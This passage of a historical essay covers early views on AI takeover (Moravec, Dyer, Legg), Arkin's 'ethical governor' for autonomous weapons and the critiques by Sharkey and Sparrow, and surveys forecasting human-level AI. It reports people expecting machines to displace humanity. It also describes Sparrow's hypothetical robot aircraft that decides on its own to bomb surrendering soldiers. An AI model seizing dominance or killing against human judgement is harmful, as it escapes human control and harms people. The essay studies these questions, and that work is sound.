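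Moravec, who had already written a book on a similar theme, *Mind Children* (1988), drew a loose parallel in *The Age of Robots* (1993) between the progress of machines and the evolution of animals. He considered industrial machinery without computers about as flexible as a single-celled organism, and compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates. He thought that a thousandfold increase in computer power during the 1990s would make possible reptile-like robots that would act for people as "literal-minded slaves". He expected later generations to equal and then surpass people, and so not to remain slaves.

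Russell described this outlook dryly in his slides. He knew of nobody who had suggested that it would be better to reduce the planet to a cinder than to preserve human civilisation. But he wrote that futurists such as Moravec and Edward Fredkin had suggested that once humanity had fulfilled its destiny by creating a higher intelligence, its own preservation might seem less important, and he called this "something to think about, anyway."

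Russell and Norvig's *Philosophical Foundations* describes a thought experiment that helps explain Moravec's acceptance. Surgeons replace a person's neurons, one by one, with electronic devices that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. By the terms of the experiment, the patient's behaviour cannot change. Moravec was convinced that his consciousness would not change either. The philosopher John Searle was equally convinced that his own would fade away while his voice kept answering the doctors.

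Russell and Norvig leaned towards Moravec's view. They argued that if the electronic brain says "ouch" when someone pokes the patient with a stick, something in how it works must explain this, and the same explanation should apply to an ordinary brain. Either the electronic brain is conscious too, or consciousness never had any effect on what people say and do. They could not rule out the second possibility. If Moravec was right, a person could become a machine without losing anything that matters, and it makes some sense to call robots humanity's descendants, whereas if Searle was right, those robots would not be conscious.

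Even if Moravec was right about consciousness, the machines would still have to be worthy successors. A planet full of computers working on prime numbers would not be our child. People who welcomed the succession assumed that the machines would carry on something we value, but Omohundro's argument gives a reason to doubt that this would happen by itself. Those who welcomed it also said little about the people who would be alive at the time, most of whom would presumably want a say.

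### Dyer and Legg

Michael Dyer, whose field was language understanding, was at the University of California, Los Angeles. He told Kruel that the loss of human dominance was "a foregone conclusion" and put its probability at 100 percent, as AI Impacts reports. He gave no figure for extinction, but said we would avoid it only "if our robot masters decide to keep some of us around". He seems neither to have welcomed the change nor to have proposed doing anything about it.

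*Interview series on risks from AI* lists Dyer in the same batch as Monica Anderson, who had ruled out extinction. Their views don't quite contradict each other, because people could lose their dominance and survive, as gorillas have. Peter Gács, also in that batch, thought extinction unlikely even though he saw people handing their decisions to machines. Kruel didn't ask the others about dominance, so nobody knows how many would have agreed with Dyer. Dyer's certainty that people would lose their dominance is hard to defend, since a war or a plague could stop anyone from ever building the machines.

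Shane Legg's reply was probably the most alarming, given his work. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, a London company that set out to build general AI. He told Kruel that the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was maybe 5 percent, maybe 50, and that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. That range is too wide to be much of a forecast. Its lower end is still five hundred times Nils Nilsson's figure, though the two men were thinking of different periods. Most of Kruel's other respondents were more worried about something else, but Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind, and evidently thought this compatible with trying to build it.

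### How much notice colleagues took

About 1,200 universities used Russell and Norvig's textbook, so its warning was available to more students than any futurist could have reached. But the warning was in chapter 26 of 27, and a class that had to cover search, logic, probability and learning in one term may never have got to it.

The keenest readers were outside the profession. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a post on LessWrong, reproduced the main passages. One reader called the gain in legitimacy "the biggest such boost I can think of". Another complained that the textbook was wrong to say Yudkowsky wanted "checks and balances", because the phrase suggests several agents restraining one another, and this reader was fairly sure he didn't want that.

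In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that he had expected people to agree that there was an issue and start working out how to design safe systems. His nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding the argument, he wrote, but members of his audiences stood up, red in the face, and screamed that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him that he was treating machines as people, or that the argument applied only to systems that had evolved or had emotions.

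The complaint about evolution is mistaken, because the robot needs only a goal and some foresight. The complaint about economics has more merit, since the theorem he borrowed supports less than he wanted it to. He wanted a proper science of how goal-driven systems behave, and he did not ask anyone to stop building autonomous systems. He had seen no evidence that giving them good goals was extremely hard.

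The AAAI panel met at Asilomar less than a year after the Memphis talk, and its chairs did not discuss the argument in their interim report. Russell remembers that in 2010 the people who had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing were mostly outsiders. He brought his 1995 question to the main international conference in August 2013, as the subtitle of his slides *The Future of AI*, for a panel with Sebastian Thrun and Joanna Bryson. Two years later, AAAI published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which listed safety problems for its members to work on.

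## Whether to build or ban armed robots that choose their targets

*Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom* (Sharkey, 2008) estimates that the United States had more than 4,000 robots on the ground in Iraq, most of them for bomb disposal. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, became a leading critic of letting such machines decide whom to kill.

Few of the ground robots carried weapons. In June 2007 the US Army sent its first three SWORDS robots, small vehicles that could carry a machine gun, to Iraq, but apparently never used them in action. *Killing Made Easy* (Sharkey, 2012) gives two explanations. An army official said that the gun had begun to move when it should not have. Special forces soldiers joked that the robot was a resupply vehicle for the Taliban, who could hide until it rolled by, tip it over and take the gun. Another American unit killed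 insurgents hiding in alleyways with mines loaded onto MARCbots, cheap robots that looked like toy trucks and normally checked under cars for explosives.

The heavily armed robots were aircraft. The Predator drone carried two Hellfire missiles, and the larger Reaper carried up to fourteen. Crews in Nevada decided when to fire, so neither drone was an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. A few defensive systems were already close to being autonomous. The Phalanx gun on American warships, for example, could find, track and shoot at a target by itself.

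American military planners said publicly that they wanted robots to have more autonomy. In 2008 Sharkey wrote in the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility that Congress had set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. In a 2007 call for proposals, the army said that "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention should also be considered". The air force, in its plan for 2009–2047, expected people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor some decisions instead of making them. Planners wanted more autonomy partly because of staffing, since one soldier cannot steer several robots at once.

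Officials still promised that a person would approve every shot. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote that when he contacted the manager of Future Combat Systems, the army's project for a largely robotic force, the manager was "very quick to insist" on this.

Computer scientists had opposed military AI before. In the 1980s the American group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility campaigned against the "Star Wars" missile shield and DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which funded the self-driving vehicle that the agency abandoned in 1987. Its members argued that nobody should trust complex software with weapons in situations that its programmers had not foreseen and could not test. Twenty years later, roboticists were arguing about the same problem in particular machines.

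### Arkin's case for robots that behave better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech thought that armed robots could save civilian lives. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he assumed that wars would continue and that armies would eventually use autonomous robots in them. He asked whether those robots could obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do.

He did not think soldiers had set a high standard. In 2006 the US Army Surgeon General's office reported on the ethics of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 percent admitted mistreating noncombatants by needlessly hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought troops should treat them all as insurgents. Almost half the soldiers and 60 percent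 of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

Arkin concluded that it was unrealistic to expect normal human beings to keep to the laws of war in the horror of battle, even after training. He argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even at the risk of being destroyed. It can also operate without fear or anger. It might have better sensors than a soldier and combine information from more sources before shooting. It could also watch the people fighting beside it and report their crimes.

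He gave the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One suspected cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe and ignore whatever contradicts it. He thought robots need not share this weakness.

Arkin thought robots had only to behave more ethically than the soldiers they replaced, and he did not expect them to be perfect. If soldiers would kill ten civilians while taking a town and robots would kill eight, then on his view that is a reason to send the robots, and anyone who objects that robots kill civilians has to justify the two additional deaths that sending soldiers would cause.

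The argument is sound if the robots are better than soldiers, but the figures from Iraq show only that soldiers could behave better. Several of the advantages Arkin claimed also don't require the robot to choose its targets. The operator of a remote-controlled robot is in no danger and so can wait before firing, and the robot's cameras can record a war crime whoever controls the gun. Arkin replied that battles were becoming too fast for people to direct, and that operators misbehave too, citing reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan.

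He also listed reasons why armed groups kill civilians. Some, such as revenge and recklessness, are failings a machine might lack. But the list also includes genocide, punishing a population, and killing to help win the war. These are often policies, and a government that has adopted one would not need angry soldiers to carry it out. Whether its robots could be used this way depends on who writes their rules.

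### How Arkin's robot would decide

The US Army paid Arkin to turn the argument into a design. His final report to the Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes an artificial "conscience" for a robot. The three-year project funded half the time of three graduate students and a tenth of his own.

Such funding was normal, and Sparrow noted that almost every laboratory in a recent survey of leading robotics research had military money. The US Navy also funded *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report on the risks and ethics of these machines. The funding doesn't make Arkin wrong, but the organisation that funded his research on how to arm robots responsibly wanted to arm them.

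The central part of his design is the ethical governor, named after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a safe speed. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner call it a "bolt-on component" in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out. It checks every proposed use of lethal force against prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and against obligations, which come from the orders alone and state what the robot must attack.

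Let p be the robot's certainty that it has identified the target correctly, and let t be a threshold that someone sets before the mission. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the conditions that forbid an attack, and O₁, O₂ and so on are those that require one, the governor will consider firing only when

p ≥ t and ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) and (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …).

The robot may attack only if no prohibition forbids it and at least one obligation calls for it. Even then, it has to find a way of attacking that does not cause too much harm to civilians.

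In one of the team's simulations, an unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy. A hospital stands to the west of the convoy, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. The aircraft's control software proposes an attack. The governor turns the sensor readings and map data into statements it can check, such as that the aircraft has identified the target and that the convoy is inside the zone where the orders allow attacks. No prohibition applies, but the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does, so the governor then looks for a proportionate attack.

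The governor begins with the most effective weapon. The team had made up the figures for the test, giving the bomb a 90 percent chance of success against a small convoy and the Hellfire 20 percent. It tries one release point after another. Some would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. Others would damage the apartment building too much for a target with the convoy's priority, which is two on a five-point scale. The team's table permits only low collateral damage at that level.

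Eventually the governor finds a release point that spares both buildings but may kill anyone in the taxi. It lets the aircraft drop the bomb despite that risk. If it had found no acceptable release point, it would have tried less powerful weapons, and if none had worked, it would have held fire.

A human commander could lawfully make the same choice, but in the robot's case somebody decided, before anyone knew about the taxi, how much civilian harm would be acceptable in an attack on a convoy.

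A second component, the ethical adaptor, acts after an attack. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* explains that it uses a mathematical model of guilt to change the robot's behaviour when battle damage is unexpectedly high. According to a *New York Times* description repeated in Barker's *Robotic Guilt*, the program compares the destruction it expected from a weapon with what occurred. If the difference is too great, the guilt level reaches a threshold and the robot stops using that weapon. This automatic cutoff may prevent a second disaster, but only if the robot can tell how much damage it did in the first.

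The last component, the responsibility advisor, makes a named person answer for the mission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan built a prototype and described it in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009). The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and a server checks them. The operator then chooses a mission that a superior has approved, reads each obligation and ticks a box to accept it, and does the same for any prohibition that has changed since the training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for what follows.

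One person can stop an attack immediately. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, are needed to make the robot fire when the governor has blocked an attack, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out this second override, so that the robot could "only err on the side of not firing".

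The whole system existed only in simulation, and the evidence for it was slight. To test the advisor, an experimenter posed as a new user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared, which does not show whether soldiers who see the warnings behave better. A bigger gap is that the governor depends on another system to identify what the robot is looking at. Arkin and colleagues assumed that this other system would identify targets accurately and provide a measure of its certainty, and admitted that this was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Weld and Etzioni's planner had the same limitation.

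### What researchers, soldiers and the public would accept

The army contract also paid for a survey, reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007). Moshkina and Arkin advertised the survey at robotics conferences, on newsgroups and through press articles, and received 430 usable replies. Of these respondents, 234 had worked in robotics research, 127 had military experience and 69 had made policy, with some people in more than one group. They counted the other 116 as the general public.

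The respondents had chosen to take part, only 11 percent were women, and most were fairly young and liked technology, so the figures are weak evidence of what soldiers or the public at large thought. When the researchers wrote directly to 268 politicians in Georgia and Oregon, 13 replied. The researchers had more confidence in the sample of roboticists, because they had advertised the survey where most roboticists would see it.

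They asked about a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot. The table gives the share of respondents who thought it acceptable to use each in situations that involve taking human life, averaged over open warfare and covert operations at home and abroad.

| Group | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics researchers | 65% | 54% | 31% |
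| Military experience | 79% | 70% | 44% |
| Policymakers | 81% | 71% | 45% |
| General public | 64% | 49% | 25% |
| Everyone | 68% | 56% | 33% |

Survey respondents were told to assume that the robots would follow the same laws of war as soldiers, which is roughly what Arkin hoped to achieve. Most still would not let an autonomous robot kill, and the roboticists were slightly more reluctant than average. Those who refused may not have believed the assumption, or they may have objected to a machine making the decision however well it behaved, and their answers don't show which.

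Eighty-five percent of respondents accepted the use of an autonomous robot for reconnaissance, but only 30 percent accepted it for crowd control. Two-thirds wanted to hold robots to higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59 percent thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. Fifty-three percent saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit of using robots in war, and 67 percent saw the risk to civilians as a significant concern, so quite a few people must have given both answers.

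### Sharkey on civilians and proportion

Sharkey thought that a robot could not obey the laws of war, because nobody could write them as a program. You can tell a computer, "if civilian, do not shoot", but you then have to tell it what a civilian is. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, found that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian, in effect, as anyone who is not a combatant, and counts a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Soldiers use common sense to decide who fits that definition.

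Even with a good definition, a robot would need sensors good enough to apply it. Using cameras, lasers and heat detectors, it could detect that something was a person, but little more. Laboratory programs could recognise faces, though not reliably when people were moving in real time, and British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Uniforms would help, but the United States was fighting insurgents, who dressed like civilians. Telling the two apart requires working out what people intend. Sharkey's examples were children forced to carry empty rifles, and insurgents burying their dead.

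Arkin's team had simulated a case very like the second, based on a 2006 event in which the US military found a group of Taliban at a funeral and declined to bomb them. The governor also ruled out an attack, but only because its map showed a cemetery, and cemeteries were on its list of protected cultural property. It had no information that anyone was mourning. The rule would not have protected the same people at a burial in an unmarked field.

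The rule about doubt gives Arkin a better answer than this example suggests. A robot that doesn't have to protect itself can treat everyone as a civilian until it is sure they are not. It would only need to identify some targets with certainty, such as tanks, rather than recognise every innocent person. But such a robot would hardly ever fire at insurgents, and an army that found it useless might lower the level of certainty required before firing. Arkin later withdrew much of his claim. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he wrote that ethical robots were not a short-term goal for counterinsurgency and would first make sense in narrow situations, in wars between states. Sharkey had conceded that robots might be no worse than ordinary bombing where combatants wore clear uniforms. The two men's views on the wars America was then fighting were fairly close.

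Sharkey's second objection concerned proportionality. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". No unit exists for measuring that advantage. American forces already had a program called Bugsplat that helped them choose a bomb and predict its effects, but a person decided whether the target was worth the harm.

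Arkin's governor does put a number on military advantage, the priority from one to five. This still relies on the human judgment that Sharkey wanted, but someone makes it earlier, with less information, and the robot can't revise it in response to something nobody foresaw. This approach might be right for a column of tanks in a desert, but it looks much less safe in a town, where the value of a target can change in a minute.

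People also make these judgments badly. Sharkey describes how CIA operators in 2002 mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and fired a missile, killing three people who were apparently collecting scrap metal. Arkin could have used the same example to support his own case. Sharkey answered that people can be held accountable for their mistakes.

Sharkey also thought that the army was spending its money on the wrong thing. He described Arkin's robot conscience as "a bunch of complex conditionals" and warned that military spokesmen could use it to quiet critics while civilians went on dying. He would have preferred more thorough ethical training and monitoring of the troops. Some of Arkin's own evidence supports him. In the Surgeon General's report, about one marine in three and more than one soldier in four would not say that their superiors had clearly forbidden the mistreatment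 of noncombatants, which an army could try to fix without building a robot.

### Cheap robots and an arms race

Another of Sharkey's arguments, that robots were getting cheaper and easier to make, would have held even if Arkin had solved every technical problem. By Sharkey's count, 43 countries had military robot programmes. J. S. Canning, an American navy engineer, worried that other countries would copy American weapons without the safeguards, so that "We soon could be facing our own distorted image on the battlefield." Arkin had designed his governor as an addition to a robot that could already find and attack targets, so a less scrupulous army could build the robot without it.

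Sharkey expected autonomous weapons to arrive piecemeal, with little warning, and he had a precedent. American lawyers had approved the Predator as a surveillance aircraft and the Hellfire as a missile. When the air force armed the Predator with the Hellfire, the lawyers decided that the combination needed no new review. They might decide the same about an approved robot fitted with an approved gun.

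He also feared that a country able to fight without losing its own soldiers would go to war more readily. In the survey, 69 percent of respondents agreed that robots would make wars easier to start. This worry applies equally to remote-controlled drones, so it is an argument against unmanned weapons in general. Arkin's comparison between robots and soldiers also leaves out this worry. A robot army that kills fewer civilians in each war could still kill more in total if its country fights more wars.

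### Sparrow on who would be to blame

Sparrow, who taught at Monash University in Australia, was willing to assume that robots might one day distinguish civilians from soldiers. In *Killer Robots*, he imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has made no factual mistake. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. This would be a war crime if a person did it, and Sparrow asked who should be tried when a machine does.

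Blaming the programmers is natural, but it would be unfair if they had warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If the machine learns from experience, its choices also depend on what happened after it left the programmers. Blaming them would then be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

The military would usually hold the commander who sent the aircraft responsible. We hold an officer responsible when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk. Sparrow agreed that this works for existing weapons. But he argued that the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less the officer controls whom it kills, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the machine's choice.

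The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, and that we can't make a machine suffer in a way that would mean anything to the victims' families. If we built one that could suffer like a person, he argued, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so there would be little point in sending it instead.

Sparrow compared such robots to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but don't understand them well enough to be blamed for them. He thought that the least we owe our enemies is that someone should be responsible for killing them. If nobody can fairly be held responsible, he concluded, using the weapon is wrong.

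He doubted that promising human approval would solve this for long. Air combat was becoming too fast for humans to make the decisions, and an enemy could jam the radio link between a robot and its operator. Once one country had robots that could fight without supervision, the others would have a strong incentive to follow.

Arkin and colleagues, answering Sparrow, agreed that someone must be responsible and thought that their advisor could settle who it was. The typed name does keep the people involved from all blaming one another. But Sparrow's complaint was that the person held responsible might be blamed for something they could not control, and ticking a box gives the operator no more control. Consent helps a little, since it is less unfair to blame people for a risk they understood and accepted, but a junior soldier ordered to launch the mission may not feel free to refuse.

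Asked about a lethal error by an autonomous robot, 77 percent of the survey respondents held senior commanders significantly responsible, 71 percent the designer, 58 percent politicians and 41 percent the robot itself. The survey measured whom people would blame and can't settle whether that blame would be fair.

Arkin's stronger reply was that his robot would not be autonomous in Sparrow's sense. He used "autonomous" to mean only that the robot could pick out and attack a target without further human help after receiving its mission. Its rules would be readable by people and fixed during the mission, and no part of the software governing its ethics would use the kind of machine learning that makes behaviour hard to predict. Such a machine resembles artillery, which Sparrow had accepted.

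This is a good answer as far as the rules go, but the robot must also decide who is a combatant, and Arkin left that to technology that did not yet exist. The best image-recognition systems since 2012 have learned from examples, and their makers often can't say why a system gave a particular answer. An operator could read and accept every rule and still not know which people the robot would count as combatants, so Sparrow's problem would remain.

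### A ban or a pause

Sharkey wanted governments to severely restrict or ban autonomous weapons until they had discussed how such a weapon might pass an "innocents discrimination test". Arkin opposed an outright ban as premature and probably unenforceable, citing Pope Innocent II's ban on the crossbow in 1139. He argued that the laws of war already prohibited any robot that could not tell soldiers from civilians, and that a ban might stop research that could save lives.

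Yet Arkin supported a United Nations investigator's 2013 proposal for a moratorium on deploying these weapons until they met international standards. He even wrote that he was "not averse" to a ban. In practice, both men wanted armies to wait. They disagreed about what should happen in the meantime, because Arkin expected research to produce a robot fit to deploy and Sharkey doubted that it could.

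A pause also requires someone to decide when it should end. Neither man explained how to compare robots with soldiers, though Arkin's standard of doing better than soldiers sounds measurable. A simulation would include only the kinds of civilians its designers had thought of, and a trial in a real war would put civilians at risk.

The critics began to organise in September 2009, when Sharkey and Sparrow joined the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. This small group of academics called for international talks on limiting armed robots. Human Rights Watch, a much larger organisation, took up the cause on 19 November 2012, when it published the report *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Arkin thought the call for a ban was inconsistent, since Human Rights Watch had argued that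 armies had a moral duty to use precision-guided bombs in cities.

Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arkin called the directive a "quasi-moratorium" because it restricted the development and use of some kinds of lethal robot. But it did not define what level was appropriate, and senior officials could approve exceptions.

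## How soon human-level AI would come

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference to mark fifty years since the workshop that gave the field its name. The audience included the workshop's surviving participants, other prominent researchers, a few theorists and some graduate students on DARPA grants. The organisers asked them how soon machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never".

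In The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006), James Moor, the philosopher who organised the conference, said that the founders had done some of the hard things early, but "some of the easy stuff it's almost impossible to accomplish". He attributed the difficulty to the background knowledge that people pick up over a lifetime.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) later published the vote counts in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, alongside their own survey. The median respondent to that survey gave a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2040. Much of the difference between the two results comes from who was asked and how the questions were worded.

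### Five surveys and their definitions

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed 21 people in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence. The survey asked about four milestones, including the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as a person in typed conversation.

Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 survey forms in January 2011 at a conference organised by their employer, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). About a quarter of the respondents worked in AI or robotics. Alexander Kruel obtained 20 complete sets of predicted dates for human-level AI from interviews in 2011–2012.

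Müller and Bostrom ran the largest survey, in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and got 170 replies.

Except at Dartmouth, respondents named the years by which they thought human-level AI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The table shows the median answer for each probability.

| Survey | What the machine must do | Who answered | Median dates for 10% / 50% / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
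| AI@50, 2006 | Simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" as well as learning | 123 people at an anniversary conference | No such dates; 41% said over 50 years, 41% never |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | Pass a third-grade school exam | 21 people at a conference on general AI | 2020 / 2030 / 2075 |
| | Pass a Turing test | The same 21 | 2020 / 2040 / 2075 |
| | Do Nobel-quality science | The same 21 | 2020 / 2045 / 2100 |
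| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need common sense or social skills | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | 2028 / 2050 / 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–2012 | Be roughly as good as people, "perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 20 interviewees | 2025 / 2035 / 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 170 people from four groups | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 |

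### The audience and the wording

People who attend a conference on general AI mostly think it is worth working on. AI Impacts warns in *AGI-09 Survey* that the attendees surveyed were experts but probably also unusually optimistic about the timing. A 2007 online poll had 888 respondents, far more than any of these surveys, but Sandberg and Bostrom noted that AI optimists dominated it too.

Müller and Bostrom tried to measure this effect by keeping their four groups separate. People from a conference on general AI gave a median 50 percent date of 2040, while those from a more sceptical conference on the philosophy of AI gave 2048. The median was 2050 for both members of the Greek AI society and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The general AI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, which helps explain why the combined median was also 2040.

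The ten-year gap between these groups is smaller than their reputations would suggest, and their early estimates were closer still. All four gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within about a decade, by dates ranging from 2020 to 2024, which suggests that futurists were not alone in taking an early arrival seriously. The groups differed more about the consequences. People at the general AI conference, who expected such machines soonest, put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 24 percent on average, compared with 8 percent among the most-cited authors.

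But only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied, and those who thought the subject silly may have ignored the survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 of the non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer. Three did, and the dates they predicted for human-level AI did not suggest that sceptics had stayed away. This is weak evidence, because sceptics may be among the 25 who still did not answer.

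Müller and Bostrom also left answers of "never" out of their medians. Only seven people answered "never" for the 50 percent date, so this hardly affects that median, but 28 did for the 90 percent date. If those 28 are counted as answers later than 2075, only about 42 percent of respondents were 90 percent confident that human-level AI would arrive by then.

The Dartmouth question was harder than the others. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Luke Muehlhauser's suggestions that many of the voters were students, and that some took "every other aspect" to include consciousness. Another vote on the same day supports the second suggestion. Only 15 of 110 people thought that science would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. So some of those present seem to have believed that a machine could one day simulate human thought but never all of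 human intelligence.

The wording may have mattered in the other surveys as well. Kruel asked about four technical subjects and allowed for uneven ability, and the median date his respondents gave for a 50 percent chance was 2035. Sandberg and Bostrom required common sense and social skills, and their median was 2050. The two surveys had different respondents, so nobody can tell how much of the fifteen-year gap came from the wording.

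Even people at the same conference disagreed about what would be difficult. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, were surprised that some respondents expected AI to do Nobel-quality science before it passed a Turing test. One argued that a machine able to do the science would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" to pass for a person. Another thought progress in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grade child.

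### Counting the brain's operations

The survey tables list dates without the reasoning behind them, but Hans Moravec published his reasoning in enough detail for others to criticize it.

He began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, counted a million nerve fibres leaving the retina, each of which signals edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection. To match the retina, a computer would therefore have to carry out

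1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) checks Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal at chess, so the estimate is consistent with their results if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. Moravec called that plausible. The check is loose, because a tenth or a hundredth would have been about as easy to defend.

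The best supercomputers of 1998 ran a few trillion instructions a second and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec predicted from past trends that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. He thought the robots themselves would take much longer, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected them to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

Many of the field's founders thought they already had enough computing power for human-level AI. Muehlhauser records that in 1961 Minsky said it was still possible that the IBM 704, a 1950s machine, could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas" if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his first estimate of the computing power needed, in the 1970s, was a trillion operations a second. This was a million times what AI researchers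 then had, and they thought him horribly pessimistic.

In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson pointed to a gap in the argument by asking whose computer speed determined the rate of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, a laboratory could speed up progress by buying supercomputers for a few people and firing the rest. Moravec thought AI's founders had made a giant mistake by copying only conscious reasoning, because "most of our intuitive smarts is unconscious" and takes enormous computing power and knowledge.

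Deep learning supported Moravec on this point. Selman attributed its success mainly to more computing power and data, and took it as evidence for what he called Moravec's "hardware hypothesis". He remarked that nobody had predicted the advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

The surveys support that remark. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let people choose several. They sent out their first questionnaires in November 2012, after AlexNet won its contest. Only 40 percent of respondents chose neural networks, while 48 percent chose cognitive science and 33 percent chose methods nobody had yet thought of. At AGI-09, most respondents had doubted that even $100 billion a year would help much, and several thought that so much money would slow the field down. Many expected progress to come from theoretical breakthroughs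 by a few dedicated people. Some of these respondents may turn out to have given good dates, but most did not foresee how the field would progress.

Moravec's hardware forecast was accurate. A top gaming graphics card now does roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although these are not quite the same as his instructions. But nobody can make such a card do everything a person can. His estimate covers the computing power needed to run a mind, and companies use vastly more to train one. Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, complained that Kurzweil ignored deep difficulties by "equating intelligence and computing power". His complaint is fair, but people who dismissed computing power as a side issue were more mistaken than Kurzweil.

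### The record of past forecasts

A sceptic could say that people have always expected AI in about twenty years and have always been wrong. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the first half of that claim. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range.

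*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Of the expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise brought no visible benefit. They thought this unsurprising, because people develop good judgment when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out by the next day, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years may have retired before finding out.

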